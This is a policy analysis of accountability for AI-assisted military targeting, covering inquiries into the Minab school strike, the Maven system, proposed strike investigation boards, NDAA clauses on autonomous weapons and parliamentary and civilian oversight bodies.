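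### What the inquiries found

According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the Pentagon's investigators found a series of preventable failures. The military had listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years earlier. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. War planners therefore used the old classification, and the school was among the recommended targets for the first day.

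The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to finalise each one. Hegseth had also cut several of the department's civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory, and the officials did not know whether one would have raised doubts about the site. These officials took part in the inquiry, so they were well placed to know, but outsiders can't check what they left out.

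The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported on 17 September 2026. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* says the mission interviewed 73 people for a report that also covered Iran's repression of protesters, and studied satellite images, photographs and video. It used the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal court. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the United States did not answer the mission's requests.

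The mission concluded that the building was the intended target, partly because more than one missile struck it. This largely rules out a guidance failure and leaves the choice of target as the problem. The mission also said that the United States had acted recklessly and that the strike was a war crime. The White House said the UN Human Rights Council, which created the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

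The two accounts differ in a way that affects who is at fault. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission said American forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Officials cited by Bloomberg described an old entry that nobody had corrected. Both could be true, but in the first case somebody failed to confirm a fresh tip, and in the second the military failed to maintain its files.

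Legal specialists have also questioned the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) finds the analysis unconvincing, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The difficult part is recklessness, which normally means that a person knew of a serious risk and went ahead. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness for war crimes, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The mission relied partly on public statements in which Trump and Hegseth dismissed practices meant to protect civilians. They are evidence of the climate in which officers worked, but they don't show what the officer who approved this target knew about it.

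Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law cannot give the public the quick clarity it wants after an attack kills civilians. That seems right, because whether a strike was lawful depends largely on what the attackers knew and could have checked. The attackers hold that information, which makes publishing it more important.

### What gets published and what can follow

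Hegseth promised in March to share the truth about Minab once investigators had it. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been all but complete for several months. His advisers planned to hold it at least until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on. A House bill would require it to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days wouldn't begin until the Pentagon declared the report complete.

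American commands have published such findings faster before. In October 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people in an attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Centcom released a redacted report less than seven months later and disciplined 16 service members, though none faced criminal charges. But the government had not publicly accepted responsibility for Minab by the time of the UN report, and that also makes it hard to compensate the families.

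Publication can help even if the official conclusion is weak. A day after Minab, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. The Army later gave their families a report of nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them blank, which said that the Army had made "every effort" to prevent casualties. But some of the soldiers' sworn statements in the file contradicted that conclusion, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). A two-page summary would have hidden the disagreement. The families could use the soldiers' statements to argue for an outside investigation.

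### Maven and Claude

The main AI platform in the Iran campaign was the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs and lets staff manage an operation from the first proposal of a target to the orders for an attack. According to War on the Rocks, Maven was running Anthropic's model Claude, and together they helped generate and prioritise targets. Anthropic and the department were in dispute over the terms of use during the campaign. The War on the Rocks account is a commentator's statement about the whole campaign and is not evidence of how any particular building came to be on the target list.

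The officials' claims about Minab are more limited. They said that the site's old classification went into Maven, that the school emerged among the recommended targets, and that some Centcom staff relied too much on the platform's AI, expecting Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why staff expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that nothing showed its software to be at fault, and that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand a tool differently from what the contract says.

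No inquiry has published evidence that Claude proposed the school, ranked it or summarised its file. "The AI in Maven" could mean a language model, image-recognition software or a ranking formula. It is also possible that no AI made an error of its own, since a clerk working from a paper list could have copied the same false entry into the war plan.

AI could still have contributed without malfunctioning. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets, and Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. During those hours, someone might have opened a recent image and noticed the football pitch. If the staff also thought that the software would warn them about old intelligence, they would have found the lack of a warning reassuring. That would be an error of omission, which Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-recognition experiment could not test for.

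Investigators could narrow down the cause by running the February software twice, once with the file as it was and once with the analyst's 2019 note added. If the school stays on the list both times with no warning, connecting the two databases would not have been enough. If a warning appears in the second run, the missing connection becomes a much more likely cause. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Palantir's new checks have already caught some anomalies. An inquiry should apply these checks to the other targets from the opening day, because examining one strike can't show whether the database held one outdated entry or dozens.

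### Assigning fault

After a strike that involved AI, everyone involved can plausibly blame someone else. The reviewer can say that they trusted the software, the company that the customer supplied the data, and the commander that they approved what the staff recommended. The table lists where the fault might lie in the Minab case and which records would help to check each possibility.

| Possible fault | What is alleged or known | What would test it |
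|---|---|---|
| Data | The targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | The entry's edit history and the analyst's note from 2019 |
| Software | Some staff expected a warning about old intelligence; Palantir says finding such faults was not its job | A rerun of the February version, plus the training and manuals that users received |
| Analysts and reviewers | Some relied too much on the AI in Maven | A log of the images and files that each person opened |
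| Commanders and civilian leaders | They wanted a very large first-day attack, cut the civilian-harm teams and did not involve them | Orders, staffing decisions and any warnings that subordinates gave |

A criminal investigation is poorly suited to this kind of failure because it looks for one person who had both the necessary knowledge and the power to act. The analyst who noted in 2019 that the site had changed did not decide what to attack seven years later, and the officer who approved the strike may never have seen the note. In that case, neither would have committed a crime, and an investigator looking only for a crime could close the case without asking why two intelligence systems were not connected.

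Several careful reviewers can also miss the same error. If three reviewers work from different evidence and each misses one faulty target in ten, only about one in a thousand gets past all of them. But if all three rely on the same false database entry, they will tend to miss the same targets, and the share that gets past all of them could be close to one in ten. The approval form would show three signatures in both cases. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September told lawmakers that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

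Some responsibility still lies with the identifiable people who decided to attack 1,000 targets in a day and to leave out the civilian-harm staff, because they could have foreseen that errors would become more likely. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026) argues that taking the law of war seriously after Minab means learning from the failure and reforming the process to prevent the next one. An inquiry with that aim would have to examine those decisions, even though each was probably lawful on its own.

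### The Hawija commission

The Netherlands has held a civilian inquiry of this broader kind, though AI was not at issue in the strike it examined. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed a workshop in Hawija, Iraq, where Islamic State made car bombs. The explosives stored there detonated, destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood and killed at least 70 civilians. The defence minister told parliament that month that she knew of no Dutch involvement in civilian deaths. The government acknowledged its role only in November 2019, after Dutch journalists revealed it.

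Dutch prosecutors reviewed the strike and decided not to bring a criminal case. The defence ministry then appointed a commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, to establish how the attack could have killed civilians and what the armed forces should learn from it. Its mandate did not include deciding whether anyone was guilty of a crime.

The commission could study classified Dutch files and question Dutch personnel, but it could not compel the United States to help, a serious limit because the Americans had supplied most of the intelligence on the target. In January 2025, the commission reported that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on its ally's information and could have known more about the risk to people living nearby. The usual method of estimating damage did not account for explosives inside the target, an obvious gap for a strike on a bomb factory. Prosecutors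 had left these issues unresolved when they decided not to bring charges.

The inquiry finished almost ten years after the bombing, too late to help many of the survivors when they most needed it. In March 2025 the ministry found video of the strike that it had believed lost, which suggests that the commission had relied on the ministry's own knowledge of its archives. A better arrangement would let investigators search the archives themselves and seal the relevant systems within days.

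Allied AI would make the Dutch problem worse. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. If a small country's pilot attacked a building that an American program had ranked using American intelligence, a national commission would need the source data and the software's version history. The American government or the company could refuse to provide either. The smaller ally could reduce the risk of refusal by making access for investigators a condition of accepting targets from the system.

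### An accident board for strikes

One proposal is a standing investigator modelled on the boards that examine air crashes. Under international aviation rules, the purpose of a crash investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends a team to the site, determines the probable cause and makes recommendations, but it can't order anybody to follow them. It is independent of the agency that regulates airlines. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so people have somewhat less reason to hide their mistakes from it.

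A military version of the NTSB would have permanent staff who understand software and targeting, authority to open a case without the command's consent, and standing access to classified systems. It could start investigating on the first day, whereas a special commission would first have to be set up. It could also compare cases. If investigators found the same problem with outdated data in five strikes under three commanders, they would have good evidence that the fault lay in the database. The NTSB brings manufacturers into its investigations for their technical knowledge, and a strike board would need Palantir's engineers for the same reason, but it would have to exclude them from reaching the conclusions.

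The comparison with aviation is imperfect. Airlines lose customers when planes crash, whereas a military may face few consequences for killing foreigners in a country it is fighting. Investigators usually can't visit the site, and an enemy may control the witnesses. There are also far more strikes than crashes, so the board would need a rule for choosing cases. Without one, it would investigate the incidents that had most embarrassed the government. The rule could cover every incident with credible reports of at least ten civilian deaths, and a random sample of smaller ones.

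The most serious objection is that an inquiry without blame may shield wrongdoing. If a commander tells the board that he ignored a warning and prosecutors can't use that statement, the board may have made it harder to punish him. A report that focuses on causes can also describe a leader's decision as a "staffing gap" without saying who made it. After the 2021 strike in Kabul, the Air Force inspector general found no violation of the law and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and the Defense Department disciplined nobody.

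The American military's air crash investigations offer a partial model. After a serious accident, the Air Force runs a confidential safety investigation to learn the cause and a separate legal investigation whose report it can publish. Witnesses can speak freely to the safety team, but the legal investigators can collect the same flight data and question the same people. For strikes, a law could protect statements made to the investigating board while leaving every log, order and image available to prosecutors.

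The rule for referring cases to prosecutors would still need careful drafting. When the attorney general finds that a crash was probably an intentional crime, the NTSB has to let the FBI lead the investigation. A strike board that referred only intentional attacks would not have referred the Minab strike, even if it accepted the UN mission's account, because the mission alleged recklessness. The board should therefore refer any evidence that someone knew of a substantial risk to civilians and went ahead without checking.

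With that rule and a fixed publication deadline, the board would probably be better at finding causes than an inquiry set up by the attacking command. The board's deterrent value would still depend on whether prosecutors, commanders or legislators acted on its findings.

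## Legislatures: laws, reports and budgets

An investigating board can recommend that a defence ministry change how it selects targets, but a legislature can order the change and withhold funding for the targeting program until the ministry makes it. A legislature's four tools are binding rules, compulsory reports, hearings and control of money, and they work best together. Members who pass a rule but receive no reports won't know whether anybody obeys it, and the ministry can ignore their complaints about problems a report reveals if they are unwilling to withhold funding.

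The US Congress usually combines these tools in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than sixty years, so members attach proposals to it that might never pass alone. The NDAA authorises programmes, and a separate appropriations law supplies the money. Most of the reports go to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, which American law calls the congressional defense committees.

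At a hearing, members can ask a general under oath how long officers spend on each target. They can hold the hearing in private if the answer is secret, and they can subpoena a reluctant witness, although the majority party normally decides whether to do so. Without the logs, members will find it hard to tell whether the answer is accurate.

Congress often withholds small sums to get information. The Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026) would hold back 15% of the money for a development programme until the department's chief digital and AI officer briefs the armed services committees on its data platform. The bill would also restrict officials' travel until they meet prescribed objectives (Field, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Congress could use both methods to obtain the results of seeded tests without creating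 a new penalty or going to court.

### A policy or a statute

Suppose the defence secretary wanted to replace "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09 with "human accountability", which a commander could satisfy by accepting the blame afterwards. The department could issue the new wording without anyone else's consent and tell Congress within 30 days. If the old phrase were in a statute, both chambers would have to pass an amendment and the president would have to sign it.

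This difference became important when the president ordered the department to update the directive in June 2026. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that a clause by Senator Mark Kelly would effectively override that order by preventing the department from removing people from the "kill chain". A statute would set a minimum for the new directive. But Kelly's own bill allows weapons that attack without human supervision if they pass a review, so it would not guarantee that a person takes part in every decision.

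A statute is also slow to correct. If Congress requires a particular kind of manual override and engineers find a safer one, the department may have to wait a year for permission to use it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years, forcing Congress to look at it again. Expiry would suit technical requirements better than the basic duty to keep people responsible, which could lapse if Congress were deadlocked.

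### What the department must already report

Three recent NDAAs require reports on autonomous weapons, as Basumallik and colleagues describe.

| Law | What the department must tell the defence committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| NDAA for fiscal year 2024 | Any change to Directive 3000.09 and the reasons for it | Within 30 days after the change |
| NDAA for fiscal year 2025 | Its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver | Every year until the end of 2029 |
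| NDAA for fiscal year 2026 | Any waiver of the directive, with the rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days after the waiver |

These reports go to the committees, and none of the three laws requires the department to publish them. The waiver notices must be unclassified, but the department may put secrets in a classified annex, so a committee could release a notice without disclosing them. The department has said little publicly about its weapon reviews, so voters are unlikely to learn from it how many autonomous weapons it has approved.

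Committee staff know when the annual report is due, so they would notice if it didn't arrive, but they wouldn't know that a waiver notice was missing unless somebody told them about the waiver. The annual report might reveal the waiver later, but Basumallik and colleagues warn that waivers from earlier years might not appear there. They propose that the department also tell the committees when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period.

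A deadline is hard to enforce when nobody has to report meeting it. The 2026 NDAA told the department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. At the end of June, according to Basumallik and colleagues, no public material showed whether the committee existed, and the law did not require the department to tell Congress. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing on the plans in March. One persistent member of Congress can do a lot in such cases, but only on subjects that interest them.

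The reporting duties also follow the directive's definitions, so they leave out most software that recommends targets to people. Another part of the 2026 law requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but counts a system as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. A targeting program with 300 users could fall outside that requirement even if it had helped choose thousands of targets.

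The executive may face few consequences for ignoring a duty to notify Congress, as a 2014 prisoner exchange shows. The Obama administration traded five Guantánamo detainees for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier held by the Taliban, without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice. The Government Accountability Office found that the Defense Department had broken both the notice rule and the law against spending money without authority. The administration replied that a delay would have endangered Bergdahl's life and that the president had constitutional power to act. Nobody was prosecuted. A future administration could make a similar argument about a wartime waiver for an autonomous weapon.

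### The Senate committee's text for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee completed its version of the 2027 NDAA on 10 June 2026. According to Arms Control Today, the sections on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and include substantial parts of one by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, so some regulation had support from both parties. The text also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

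The committee kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the bill it mainly drew on does little to explain what a person must do. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), the Coons-Reed bill, divides weapons into two levels of "human judgment". Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to people if they fail, and Level 2 covers those that pose moderate or high risk. Because the levels are based on danger, an official could correctly place a launcher-hunting drone in Level 2 and still not know whether an operator must approve each attack.

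The committee took the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" from Kelly. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines it as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the context in which a weapon operates, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. This definition is clearer, but it requires that a person be able to intervene, not that anyone consider doing so. An officer who approved 200 targets at 20 seconds each could still meet this definition.

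Kelly's requirements also contain exceptions. A weapon must let operators supervise it and stop an attack "when appropriate given system design", and all the design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". A long-range missile that loses its radio link may need such an exception. But a manufacturer could build a drone with no way to recall it and then argue that a recall was not appropriate given the design. A better rule would require a senior official to explain each exception in writing to the defence committees.

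Kelly's bill has stronger record-keeping requirements than the committee text. It would require a weapon to record how it selected targets, its decision logic and the operator's actions, in enough detail for somebody to review an attack afterwards. Arms Control Today's account of the committee text lists only target selection data and logic, which would leave out the operator's actions.

The committee would also write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law. At present three senior officials must approve such a weapon at each stage. The Coons-Reed bill would give that decision to the under secretary for research and engineering, who must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before fielding. Fewer officials could then refuse a weapon, and the one who decides is also responsible for developing new technology. The bill would let this under secretary waive an updated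 legal review for more than a year during a conflict, while the directive lets no one waive legal review.

Other parts of the Coons-Reed bill are stricter than the directive. Each approval would last three years, so a weapon could not stay approved indefinitely on the strength of tests of old software. The bill also covers "artificial intelligence capabilities", which could bring a targeting program under senior review for the first time. But it also exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", the same words that leave such programs outside the directive. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), a separate bill by Senator Adam Schiff, is clearer because it expressly includes weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets.

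Coons and Reed would also exempt a weapon that lacks continuous human monitoring if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objected within 30 days. This would give the committees a chance to act before the weapon went into use, which they don't have with waivers. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot block executive action by a vote of one chamber, so a president could argue that a committee's objection has no legal force.

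Kelly would give the decision to the director of operational test and evaluation, the usual critic of officials who field weapons. Nobody could field a weapon able to select and engage targets without human supervision until the director had certified it, and a significant software update would require new tests. The director, who can now only report on weapons, could then block their fielding. According to Arms Control Today, the committee text makes the director responsible for ensuring that covered systems work as expected in realistic conditions. Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink to 46 staff, so it would struggle to do that for every weapon and AI program in the department.

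The committee's incident repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's version, modelled on aviation safety reporting, includes cases in which a system selected the wrong target but nobody attacked it. Such cases could reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Kelly proposes that the department brief the defence committees on the trends in secret twice a year.

The nuclear clause is the clearest, and prohibits the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the text also essentially bans lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but the word "appropriate" makes that ban vague. The nuclear clause does not prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, whereas a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under this clause, a president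 could make the launch decision personally but rely on an AI assessment of whether an attack was under way.

### Detection and consequences

None of these clauses sets a fine or a prison term. The table shows who would probably detect a breach of each clause if it became law, and what consequences could follow.

| Clause | Who could detect a breach | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment and ultimate human responsibility | Investigators after a strike, if they have the operator's log | A dispute over what was appropriate; Congress could tighten the wording |
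| Means of intervention | Testers who try to stop the weapon | Redesign, or under Kelly's bill a refusal to certify |
| Records of target selection | An auditor who asks for a log and finds it incomplete | Discipline by superiors, or a hold on the programme's money |
| Codified review | An auditor who finds an approval missing | The department would be fielding the weapon unlawfully, and Congress could stop its funding |
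| Incident repository | The operator who saw the incident, or a colleague | An inspector general's inquiry if somebody complains |
| Ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | A few people who work on nuclear command systems | Congress could stop funding the system, provided that it learned in time |

Auditors and testers could check the clauses on review, intervention and records without judging anyone's state of mind. The repository depends on people reporting their own unit's mistakes, so Kelly's bill would protect operators who raise concerns about a weapon's reliability or screens. The clauses on judgment are the closest to the pledge and the hardest to enforce. Congress could improve them by requiring the department to send it catch rates from seeded tests.

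Congress could attach a stronger consequence to a clause by writing it as a ban on spending. American law makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has forbidden them to spend. Prosecutors have almost never used this law, but department lawyers and budget officers take the risk seriously, and some would refuse to process a forbidden payment.

### The House text and the final law

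The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House bill would leave most of the policy to the department and give it a year to update its rules on autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues report that the new rules would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures to identify who authorised, supervised and ended a use of force. The bill would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents.

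Requiring the department to name the responsible people is useful, but the department could comply using existing paperwork. The Senate's rules on design and records would produce more evidence about the decision itself.

A bipartisan House bill would require people to check what AI proposes. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would require human oversight, approval or a person in the loop for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For five years, commanders would also have to verify each target with a second source. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would allow any second source that is "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence".

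The bill's check against a non-AI source could catch a program that mistook a crane for a launcher, but it might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated database entry for the site could count as a non-AI source if a person had typed it. A rule requiring recent imagery would have been more likely to expose the error. The bill also exempts missile defence.

By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted a 2027 NDAA, so none of these clauses was law. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate bill in July because of the war with Iran and the overall level of spending. The vote was 50–46, short of the 60 needed. Staff began reconciling the House bill with the Senate committee's text in September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in November that the leaders of the armed services committees hoped to agree on a compromise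 within weeks, and still thought enactment likely.

When the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, any bill it has not passed will expire. Democrats will then control both chambers and could write stricter clauses, but they would have to start again, and the president could veto the result. Attaching AI rules to a bill that Congress nearly always passes is good strategy, but a dispute about Iran can then delay them. Kelly voted against the committee's bill, even though it contained his own provision, because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the war.

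### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The department's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command gives Congress a chance to bargain. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes a memo, published on 3 December, in which the department aims to establish the four-star command by October 2027. The department plans to name a leader for the president to nominate by early January. It is also seeking legislation to give the command "acquisition and service-like authorities", which would let it buy equipment and prepare forces somewhat as the Army or Navy does.

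The president can create a combatant command without new legislation, but needs Congress to make it powerful. The Senate must confirm its commander, and senators could first ask the nominee to promise them access to test results. Congress would also have to provide new money and pass a law giving the command its own purchasing authority, as it did for Special Operations Command in the 1980s despite resistance from the Pentagon.

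Congress could authorise the command to buy its own weapons for two years and withhold the last 15% of the command's first budget until Congress receives an independent test of how often operators notice bad recommendations. The command would not get that money without the test, and poor results would give members a reason not to renew its powers.

Congress may be reluctant to use this leverage because many members also want the command. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* quotes the Senate committee as saying that the command would "encourage the Department to adopt the future of warfare". Press accounts differ on whether the committee's text requires the department to create the command. Arms Control Today describes the text as a mandate, while Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for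 Autonomous Systems* reports that it gives the department permission. Congress would have more leverage if the text only gives permission, because a department ordered to create the command would have little reason to accept conditions.

The way Congress funds military AI also affects how easily it can attach conditions. The administration's 2027 request included $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative in a package meant to pass by budget reconciliation, according to Legal 500. Reconciliation needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and its rules exclude most provisions that do not directly affect the budget. The majority could therefore fund thousands of drones without the minority's votes, but would find it difficult to add rules on human judgment. By December the package seemed unlikely to pass, which left the regular spending bills, where Congress can impose such rules.

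### Parliamentary scrutiny in Britain

The British Parliament has less control over military AI than Congress does. No British statute requires the Ministry of Defence to keep its policy on human control or to tell Parliament about each new autonomous weapon. The House of Commons votes on defence spending but has not refused a government's request for money in about a century. The government also normally has a majority there, so members who rebel over a weapons programme could threaten their own party's ministers.

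Parliament's strongest contribution so far has been a House of Lords inquiry. The committee on AI in weapon systems, appointed in January 2023, took evidence from officers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners. Its report, *Proceed with Caution* (December 2023), found that the government's practice did not yet match its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible". The committee recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life, and give Parliament the information and time it needed to scrutinise the policy.

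The government replied in February 2024 that it would not adopt an official definition, because a narrow one could soon be out of date and might hamper international talks. It repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Without an agreed definition, members could not easily check this. The committee had also wanted Britain to lead efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The government promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons but did not rule out AI in the systems around them.

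The Lords could debate the reply but couldn't withhold money or compel ministers to accept a recommendation. The committee had been set up for a single inquiry and closed after reporting, so nobody was responsible for checking each year what the ministry had done. The ministry adopted "meaningful human control" in JSP 936 eleven months after the report. The inquiry may have helped, although officials were already working on the directive and a new government had taken office.

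The British inquiry still had an advantage over American reporting because most of its evidence was public. Outside experts could correct ministers, and journalists could compare the government's reply with the inquiry's recommendations. A permanent committee with access to secret files could investigate further. The Intelligence and Security Committee already has such access when it examines the British intelligence agencies, but the Commons Defence Committee has no comparable right to see classified material.

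### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, explains why legislatures may find military AI harder to oversee than older weapons. Secrecy already makes most national security decisions a black box to the public. AI adds a second one, because even officials with every security clearance may be unable to explain how a program reached its result. A senator with permission to read the file might therefore not find the explanation there.

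Deeks worries that this will make it harder to know whether agencies are obeying the law, acting competently and giving good reasons for what they do. Her concern fits software such as Maven well. In principle a member could order the release of an analyst's memo and judge its argument, but to judge a score of 82 the member would also need the data, the test results and an explanation of what the score means.

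Deeks proposes, among other remedies, a law for high-risk national security AI based partly on the rules for covert action. American law requires the president to approve each covert operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees of Congress. A similar rule would make the president personally responsible for decisions such as the first use of a weapon that attacks people without human approval of each target, and would require notice to the committees while they could still object. Deeks also wants Congress to acquire more technical expertise, and agencies to involve lawyers and engineers in serious internal reviews. She sees allies as another source of pressure, since they can refuse to work with systems they don't trust.

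Presidential approval would be most useful for a small number of important decisions. It would not show how carefully a night shift reviewed its targets, and a president who wanted fewer restrictions might approve every request. Agencies would also have a reason to describe systems as low-risk to avoid needing approval. Congress could limit this by defining which systems require approval, such as any that propose people as targets.

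The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects gives some idea of what secret oversight can achieve. The CIA initially told only a few congressional leaders about the programme, and they could not discuss it with most of their colleagues or staff. The committee began a full study in 2009, though most of its Republicans later stopped taking part. Its staff examined more than six million pages, and the study found that the agency had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. The public did not see a summary until December 2014, years after the programme had ended.

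To oversee targeting software, the staff would also need to understand its training data, its error rates and what the operator sees on screen. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on such subjects. GAO has since built up a technology team, and its October 2026 review of Pentagon AI projects shows it can obtain useful answers. But few people have both the technical skill and the necessary clearance, and companies can pay them far more than a committee can.

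Party loyalty affects whether members use what they learn. A majority may avoid hearings that would embarrass a president of its own party, and the minority usually can't issue subpoenas alone. The change of control in January 2027 should make hearings more likely, since Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. Ideally, the most important reports would not depend on elections. Congress could give the senior minority member of each defence committee a legal right to the same logs and test results as the chair.

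Even a well-staffed committee could read only a small share of the decisions. Two specialists who each worked 1,600 hours a year and spent half an hour on each record could examine 6,400 records a year. A unit that approved 5,000 recommendations a day would produce that many in less than a day and a half.

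## Independent civilian inspectors and review boards

Legislators have time to read only a few targeting records, so close oversight of military AI needs permanent staff. An independent civilian inspectorate would employ full-time investigators who had security clearance and took no orders from the armed forces. Unlike an accident board, it could look for careless reviews before a strike went wrong. No government is publicly known to have created such a body for military AI, but several countries have inspectors who could do part of the job.

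### Proposals for a dedicated body

Few people have published a plan for a civilian body of this kind. *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published by Just Security and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, is the most detailed. It proposes an oversight authority for all AI in US national security systems, including autonomous weapons. When it appeared, the Biden administration had just ordered federal agencies to manage the risks of their AI but had exempted national security systems.

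The model for this authority is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body that reviews American counterterrorism programmes. The new authority would have full-time members with six-year terms, some of them experts in machine learning. It could read classified documents, question officials, and examine training data, test results and the models themselves. It could also subpoena companies through the attorney general. Each agency would have to tell it about existing and planned AI systems. The authority could recommend that an agency stop using a system but could not order it to. It would have to seek declassification of its reports.

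As drafted, the authority would weigh the need for a system against risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. That test suits surveillance better than air strikes because it does not cover the lives of foreign civilians or whether an officer made a real decision. Congress would have to add both to the mandate and provide far more staff than the existing board has had. According to the Brennan Center, at the end of 2023 the board employed 25 people, only one of them identified as a technologist, and had issued eight public reports and four follow-ups since its creation in 2007.

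*How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) proposes that EU member states report any targeting error wholly or partly caused by AI to a security-cleared body, perhaps under the European Defence Agency. This body would keep an anonymised database for parliamentary overseers and give researchers a redacted version. The paper also proposes that the European Parliament's defence subcommittee hire technical specialists and publish a yearly assessment of human control in member states' military AI. Neither body could block a system. Governments would brief the subcommittee voluntarily, and a ministry could avoid reporting an error by attributing it to an old database entry instead of the AI.

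A third proposal concerns the decision to go to war. Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, suggests an AI oversight body so that identifiable people take responsibility for decisions that software has shaped. A policy brief in Erskine's 2025 collection, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, makes the body advisory and places it within the military's structure. Its members would include ethicists, lawyers and people from civil society, but also decision-makers and developers. The brief calls this a mechanism for democratic oversight, but a body with that position and membership would resemble an ethics panel more than an inspectorate.

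Congress has concentrated on other safeguards. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills and finds provisions for monitoring, records and reports to Congress, but describes no new outside inspector. Khachatryan's *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* recommends recurring legal reviews signed by legal, technical and operational authorities, and tamper-resistant records of every input and decision. Those records would be very useful to an inspector, but the proposal does not create an inspector's role.

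Some lawyers may see no need for a new body. West (2024) argues in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that the existing rules on command and state responsibility are sufficient, and that the main task is to give commanders predictable systems, training and discipline. Those rules may be enough to determine who is liable once the facts are known, but outsiders have struggled to establish the facts in Minab and Gaza.

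### Inspectors that already exist

Six existing bodies show what powers a government might give an inspectorate.

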